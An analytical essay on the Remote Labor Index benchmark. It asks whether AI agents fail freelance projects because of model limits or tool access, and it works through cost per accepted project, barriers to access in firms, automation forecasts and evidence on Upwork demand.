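Transcribing music, one of the short jobs that agents fail at, shows how hard it is to separate model limits from a lack of tools. The July setup included MuseScore, which writes sheet music, and Audacity, which edits recordings. If a model accepts only text and images, it can't listen to the recording, so it needs another program to identify the notes. The failure would then be partly due to tool access, though a model that could hear well wouldn't need the program.

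The other job is playtesting a real-time game. The harness sends the model a screenshot, waits for it to click or type, and then takes another screenshot. In a fast game, the character may die between screenshots. A faster model or a harness that paused the game between actions would help. Models do far better when the game waits for them. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty of Slay the Spire, a turn-based card game that also requires clicking the right things over a long session.

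The July results don't rule out some effect of length, because the models passed so few projects. If we divide the 240 projects by length into five groups of 48, Fable 5's 38 passes average about eight per group. The 95% interval for the pass rate in a group with eight passes runs from 9% to 30%, so a moderate decline with length could easily go unnoticed.

Length may matter within a single type of work even though it doesn't matter overall. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, such as coding. If the long RLI projects include more of the work that models are good at, this could hide a fall in pass rates with length within each field. Comparing short and long projects of the same type, such as animations of ten seconds and ten minutes, would test this. Fable 5.2's 99 passes should be enough for a first attempt.

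## What does each explanation imply for automation in the near term?

A firm can fix a poor setup itself but must wait for developers to improve the model, so the two explanations lead to different forecasts of how quickly automation will spread.

### What each explanation predicts

If access and harnesses are the main constraint, existing models should do much better as soon as firms open their software to them. The gains would vary by firm. Suppose a model has the skill for 40% of the projects at each of two firms, and skill and access are independent. If one firm gives the agent adequate access on 90% of its projects and the other on only 20%, the agent could automate 36% of projects at the first firm and 8% at the second. The pace of automation would depend mainly on integration work, and automation could keep spreading for some time even if no developer released a better model.

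If models are the main constraint, integrating agents with a firm's software would help little. Success rates would rise mainly when developers release new models, and they would rise at about the same time in firms that had done no integration work. Some office work seems to follow this pattern. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that the best agent completed 43% of a set of workplace tasks in 2024 and 97.7% in 2026, and that scores rose smoothly with model release date. But missing software is probably less of an obstacle in tasks such as sending emails than in animation or 3D design.

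If the model and the setup interact, a firm might connect its software to an agent, see almost no return for a year, and then see a large one when a new model arrives. A manager who judged the integration by its first-year results would cancel it too early. In the earlier invented two-by-two example, the new setup added only 3 points with the old model but 10 with the new one.

| Main constraint | Existing model, software newly opened | New model, no integration | What would count against it |
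|---|---|---|---|
| Access and harnesses | Large gain | Small gain | Agents get the missing programs and still fail the same projects |
| The model | Small gain | Large gain | An old model improves sharply when only the setup changes |
| Both, interacting | Small gain | Small gain | A new model helps unprepared firms as much as prepared ones |

The extreme versions of the first two explanations already look wrong. RLI scores barely moved when the organisers first added software and time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles when only the setup changed.

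### What an accepted project costs

An agent can pass more projects and still not be worth using. Let c be the cost of one attempt, r the cost of reviewing the result, and p the chance that the client accepts it. A firm that tries 100 projects spends 100(c + r) and gets 100p accepted ones, so

expected cost per accepted project = (c + r) ÷ p

The table uses the July 2026 budget caps as the cost of an attempt:

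| Cost of review | Claude Opus 4.8 ($50 cap, 8.3%) | Claude Fable 5 ($150 cap, 15.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | $949 |
| $9 | $708 | $1,006 |
| $86 | $1,632 | $1,494 |

The $86 figure is Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate of the cost of an expert's review of a GDPval deliverable, which took 109 minutes on average. At the same hourly rate, the 11.4 minutes that an RLI judge needed would cost about $9. A client would probably need longer, because the judge had the professional's version for comparison. If a review costs more than about $61, Fable 5 is cheaper per accepted project than Opus 4.8, because it produces fewer failures to check.

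The formula also gives the freelancer's price above which an agent is worth trying first. If a client tries the agent and hires a freelancer for a price H when it fails, the expected cost is c + r + (1 − p)H. This is less than H when (c + r) ÷ p is less than H, ignoring delays and the time spent checking the freelancer's work. Even with free review, Opus 4.8's threshold is $600, just below RLI's mean price of $632.60. It is also three times the median of $200, so on a typical project the client would have done better to hire the freelancer straight away.

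These figures overstate the agents' fees, because a cap is the most an agent may spend. The Center for AI Safety hasn't published average spending, but if Opus 4.8 spent $20 on a typical attempt, its cost per accepted project would be $240 before review.

Cost comparisons that leave out review can make weak agents look cheap. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that two OpenHands agents cost $0.94 and $2.39 per task, compared with $24.79 for a person. RLI's first agents cost an average of $2.34 per project. At that price, an agent with a 2.5% success rate would cost $94 per accepted project without review, but more than $3,500 if every submission needed an $86 review, with nearly all of that money spent on reviewing failed projects.

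Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called "autoflation", the percentage by which agents reduce the cost of completing all 240 projects. For each project, it uses the cheaper of the professional's price and the cost of an agent's successful attempt. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts and review, as if the client knew in advance which agent would succeed, so it is best treated as an upper limit on the savings.

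On the other hand, the formula for accepted projects treats a failed deliverable as worthless, though a freelancer might be able to repair it. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much this matters on GDPval. An expert needs 404 minutes for a task, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes for a draft that graders rate better than the expert's work 39% of the time. If the expert reviews the draft and does the task from scratch whenever it falls short, the work goes 1.12 times as fast as it would without GPT-5. If repairing the draft took no time, the work would go 3.56 times as fast.

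Even a perfect model working at GPT-5's speed couldn't beat that upper figure while someone spends 109 minutes reviewing every draft. Neither better models nor better software access would raise it much unless they also made the work easier to check.

A client can improve p without changing the model or the setup by choosing suitable projects. Opus 4.8 passed 20 of 240. If, for example, 12 of those passes came from 30 projects of a kind that agents do well, such as interactive charts, each accepted project in that group would cost about $148 with the $50 cap and a $9 review, compared with about $1,550 in the rest. Suitable projects are hard to recognise, since the hours a job takes a person are a poor guide.

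### When a better harness loses money

A heavier harness with a critic and several rounds of revision raises both p and c. If c + r rises by a larger factor than p, each accepted project costs more than before. These numbers are invented:

| | Light harness | Heavy harness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $20 | $80 |
| Cost of review | $10 | $10 |
| Success rate | 10% | 20% |
| Cost per accepted project | $300 | $450 |
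| Expected saving on a $200 project | −$10 | −$50 |
| Expected saving on a $1,000 project | $70 | $110 |

The heavy harness would double a benchmark score but lose $50 on every $200 project. For a $1,000 project it is the better choice, even though it costs more per accepted project. The extra $60 raises the success rate by 10 percentage points, which is worthwhile when the freelancer charges more than $600. The heavy harness also compares better when review is expensive. With an $86 review, it would cost $830 per accepted project, compared with $1,060 for the light one.

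A firm that wants to leave an agent unattended also has to pay for reliability. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol was the cheapest per successful attempt, at $0.127. The ranking changed when the researchers divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it completed on every attempt. GPT-5.4 then came first, at $6.80, and GPT-6 Astra rose from eighth to second.

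Fable 5.2's 41.3% success rate makes automation considerably more economical. Anthropic doesn't give the budget, but with a $150 cap per attempt, each accepted project would cost about $364, or $572 if every attempt also needed an $86 review. The agent would then be worth trying on many of the larger projects. On a project at the median price of $200, the attempt and review together would still have to cost less than about $83 to save money.

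### What blocks access in firms?

Firms often already have the software an agent needs, but the agent may not be able to use it. The licence may cover only named employees, the login may send a code to someone's phone, or security rules may forbid the agent from installing programs or sending a client's files to an outside model. A firm can solve some of these problems with money, but others require its lawyers or security staff to accept a new risk.

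Older programs without a programming interface are a different kind of obstacle, because an agent can still operate them through the screen if its model is good enough. Gao and colleagues found that models differ greatly in this skill, so the same program could be almost unusable for one model and only slow another down.

Company context is easy to overlook because benchmarks usually supply what the agent needs. Brand and Burnham point out that RLI, GDPval and APEX-Agents all separate tasks from a company's wider policies, processes and strategy. An employee may know things nobody has written down, such as that a client hates a certain shade of blue or that the legal department must see every advertisement. An agent with access to every file would still lack this knowledge, but it could learn it from a colleague who answered its questions.

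Good measurements of how often each of these barriers stops an agent are hard to find. Employer surveys mostly measure outcomes. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, but only 14% reported reductions a year later. Difficult integration could explain the gap, but so could weak models, cautious managers or growing demand for the firms' products. Among the 2026 respondents, 39% expected cuts over the following year.

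Better access isn't always enough, as Epoch AI's test of its own office work showed, and a firm may have good reason to withhold it. Security rules depend partly on how reliable the model is. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Fable 5 took a harmful wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, on 1.9% of tasks. A firm that gave it 1,000 similar tasks a week could expect about 19 such mistakes, and might sensibly refuse it access to the customer database. An observer would see only an access barrier, even though the firm was responding to a weakness of the model. The firm might relax the rule for a more reliable model. Access could therefore improve soon after a new model is released, and an observer could easily credit the wrong change for any gain in automation.

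### Does a restricted test predict results in a restricted firm?

If a firm restricts an agent in the same ways a test does, the test's low score is a fair forecast for that firm, even if it underestimates the model's ability. A studio that gives an agent one hour on a Linux machine with no 3D software should expect results like those of October 2025. A test with everything installed would show what the studio could gain by relaxing its restrictions.

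A firm's restrictions rarely match RLI's exactly, though. A design studio probably has Photoshop, which RLI's desktop lacked, but may forbid the downloads that RLI allowed. RLI also gives agents a complete brief, which makes its projects easier than much of a firm's work. But RLI doesn't let agents ask questions, whereas an employee at a firm could enter a login code or point out that the stem has come off the earbud. A minute of such help might be enough to complete a project that would count as a failure in RLI.

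A restricted benchmark therefore probably understates how useful an agent would be as an assistant in a similarly restricted firm. It may overstate how much the agent could do there alone, because the firm's tasks depend on context that the benchmark supplies. A firm could test how much its restrictions matter by running one model on 20 past projects, first under its normal rules and then with the restrictions removed. Twenty projects would be too few to detect a small difference, but they should reveal a large one.

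### Forecasts based on RLI's rise

Brand and Burnham expect high benchmark scores to change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating to agents and checking the results, as many programmers already do. They made this argument in February 2026, when RLI's top score was about 4%, but it doesn't depend on scores staying low, because RLI doesn't test whether an agent can deal with clients or work in a team.

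Delegating has its own risks. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who hands a share d of tasks to an AI system. Without any checking, the overall success rate is

(1 − d) × the worker's success rate + d × the AI's success rate

If a worker who succeeds on 90% of projects hands half of them to an agent that succeeds on 41%, the overall success rate falls to about 66%. The worker might still prefer this if the time saved were valuable enough and someone else bore the consequences of the failures.

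Hinchcliffe draws a much more urgent conclusion from rising RLI scores, warning of a "labor cliff" as automation outpaces society's ability to create new work. He bases this on the top score having doubled roughly every three months, though he warns against projecting the doubling to 2030. The doubling can't continue even through 2027, because two more doublings would take the top score from 41.3% to 165%.

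A logistic curve is more reasonable because it flattens as it approaches 100%. A curve through the scores of 2.5% and 41.3% would reach about 78% in May 2027 and just under 95% in November 2027. But those two scores come from different setups, and organisers can't repeat a gain that came from installing Blender or extending the time limit from one hour to 24. The curve also assumes that no large group of projects will stay out of reach, as could happen if clients want files made in software that doesn't run on Linux.

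Forecasters thought a rapid rise was possible. In an early 2026 snapshot of Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, traders thought a top score of 20–30% by the end of the year was most likely, but gave about a one-in-three chance to 40% or more. The market counts only official results from the benchmark's organisers, and an agent's computing power must not cost more than a human would be paid for the same work. Anthropic's 41.3% may therefore not count.

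*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) extrapolates from thousands of workers' evaluations of AI output on text-based tasks. If progress continues at its recent pace, by 2030 AI would complete most of these tasks to a minimally acceptable standard 88% to 97% of the time, and to a superior standard 78% to 91% of the time. The projection treats new model releases as the source of progress, so it effectively adopts the model explanation. This assumption is more reasonable for text than for animation, which requires more specialized software.

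Employment forecasts are much less dramatic. The median forecast in Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is for US employment to rise 1% by 2027, then be 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. One forecaster there expects AI's limitations and slow adoption to delay the effects, but adds that competition from heavy users could speed them up. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including employees of AI companies, expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual US economic growth of only 2.5%.

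These forecasts are compatible with a high RLI score. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks, because customers may want to deal with a person, someone may have to be accountable, or lower prices may increase demand. OpenAI has an interest in a reassuring answer, but the argument is standard in economics.

But freelancers have less protection than employees. When a marketing manager delegates an animation to an agent and checks the result, the manager's job changes in the way Brand and Burnham describe, while the freelancer who used to make the animation loses the whole sale.

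### What has happened to freelance demand?

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study for OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do in ChatGPT with what clients request on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of sampled ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of Upwork postings. Video and animation made up 1.0% of conversations and 10.0% of postings.

Categories of work that were relatively common in ChatGPT use tended to lose share of postings on Upwork. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, content writing's share fell by 0.57 percentage points, while the share of video and animation rose by 1.38. From early 2023 to late 2025, 43 of 63 categories fitted this pattern. Web development was rare in ChatGPT use, yet its share fell by 1.98 points in the most recent year.

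AI has also created freelance work. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for others in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher, but freelancers hired through AI-related postings worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days, so the projects seem to be larger rather than better paid by the hour.

Chin and colleagues report each category's share of postings, which can grow even as the number of postings in that category falls. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), Upwork postings fell 19.1% overall in the first half of 2026, and entry-level postings fell 29.3%. If the 19.1% is also a comparison with a year earlier, video and animation postings fell by about 6% despite their larger share, and content writing postings fell by about 44%. These estimates are rough because they combine figures from different sources.

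A more careful estimate found a smaller effect on demand. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT's release, demand fell by about 7% in the most exposed categories. Profiles, education and client ratings also predicted who got hired less well than before, while the posted hourly rate predicted it better. Competition among freelancers may have contributed to this. Upwork (2026) reported that the share of skilled US knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a year, though this comes from its own survey.

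Huxiu also reports that Upwork's management told investors AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. A client who asks ChatGPT for a product description pays almost nothing and can check the result in a minute, so small text jobs can be worth automating even though the cost calculation makes cheap projects the least attractive ones to give an agent. These jobs can disappear without an elaborate harness or access to professional software, so their decline is weak evidence of when agents will take over animation or 3D design.

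Many freelancers now delegate work to AI themselves. In interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), 21 said they used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand, and 13 said both. One designer said AI takes at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. Working faster helps freelancers who can find more clients, but clients can use the same tools.

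These data can't separate the model explanation from the access explanation. Chin and colleagues didn't estimate causal effects, and they measured ChatGPT conversations rather than work by agents with professional software. Their Upwork data also end in June 2026, before the release of Fable 5.2. Postings from 2027 will be more informative. A rapid fall in postings for video and 3D work would suggest that clients could use the new models with little integration. A slow fall would be harder to interpret, because clients might be struggling to connect their software or might have tried the agents and rejected the work.
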